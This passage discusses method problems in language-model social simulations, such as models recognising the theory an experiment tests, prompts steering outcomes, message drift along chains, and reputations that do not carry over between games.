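A language model may also do well because it recognises the game. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes an audit of 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models. Given the instructions, six recent models correctly identified what the experiment was about in 65% of cases overall and about 77% of cases in studies of cooperation, reciprocity and trust. They also classified about half the prompts as steering agents towards a particular result.

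Language models can behave differently when they recognise the theory being tested. In one experiment, agents decided whom to befriend. Their friendships fitted a well-known theory of social balance 61% of the time when the prompt listed who liked whom, but only 34% of the time when agents had to work this out from conversation and the theory was harder to recognise. Zhu and colleagues named the donation game in their prompts and, in the main experiments, also named the kind of equilibrium to look for. A model trained on texts about indirect reciprocity could therefore reproduce the textbook answer without having learned anything from ordinary gossip.

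The auditors also repeated an experiment in which 15 agents passed a message along a chain. The original researchers had told agents to be as accurate as possible, and the message changed little. When the auditors removed that instruction, its meaning drifted faster. This drift can't occur in Zhu and colleagues' games because everyone reads the original comment. It could occur in RepuNet, where each listener keeps its own summary of what it heard.

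Comparing models doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining either, since models also differ in later training. DeepSeek-V3.1 even behaved differently in its thinking and non-thinking modes, which share the same pretraining. When future payoffs counted for little, it gave 27% of the time in non-thinking mode and never in thinking mode.

The agents' information about each other also disappears when the game ends. An agent that stops helping Max after reading "Max refused again" is responding to text in its prompt, and the model's weights don't change. If the researchers start a new game with an empty message log, the same model will have no record of what Max did. His reputation would carry over only if they included the old messages in the new prompt or trained the model on them.
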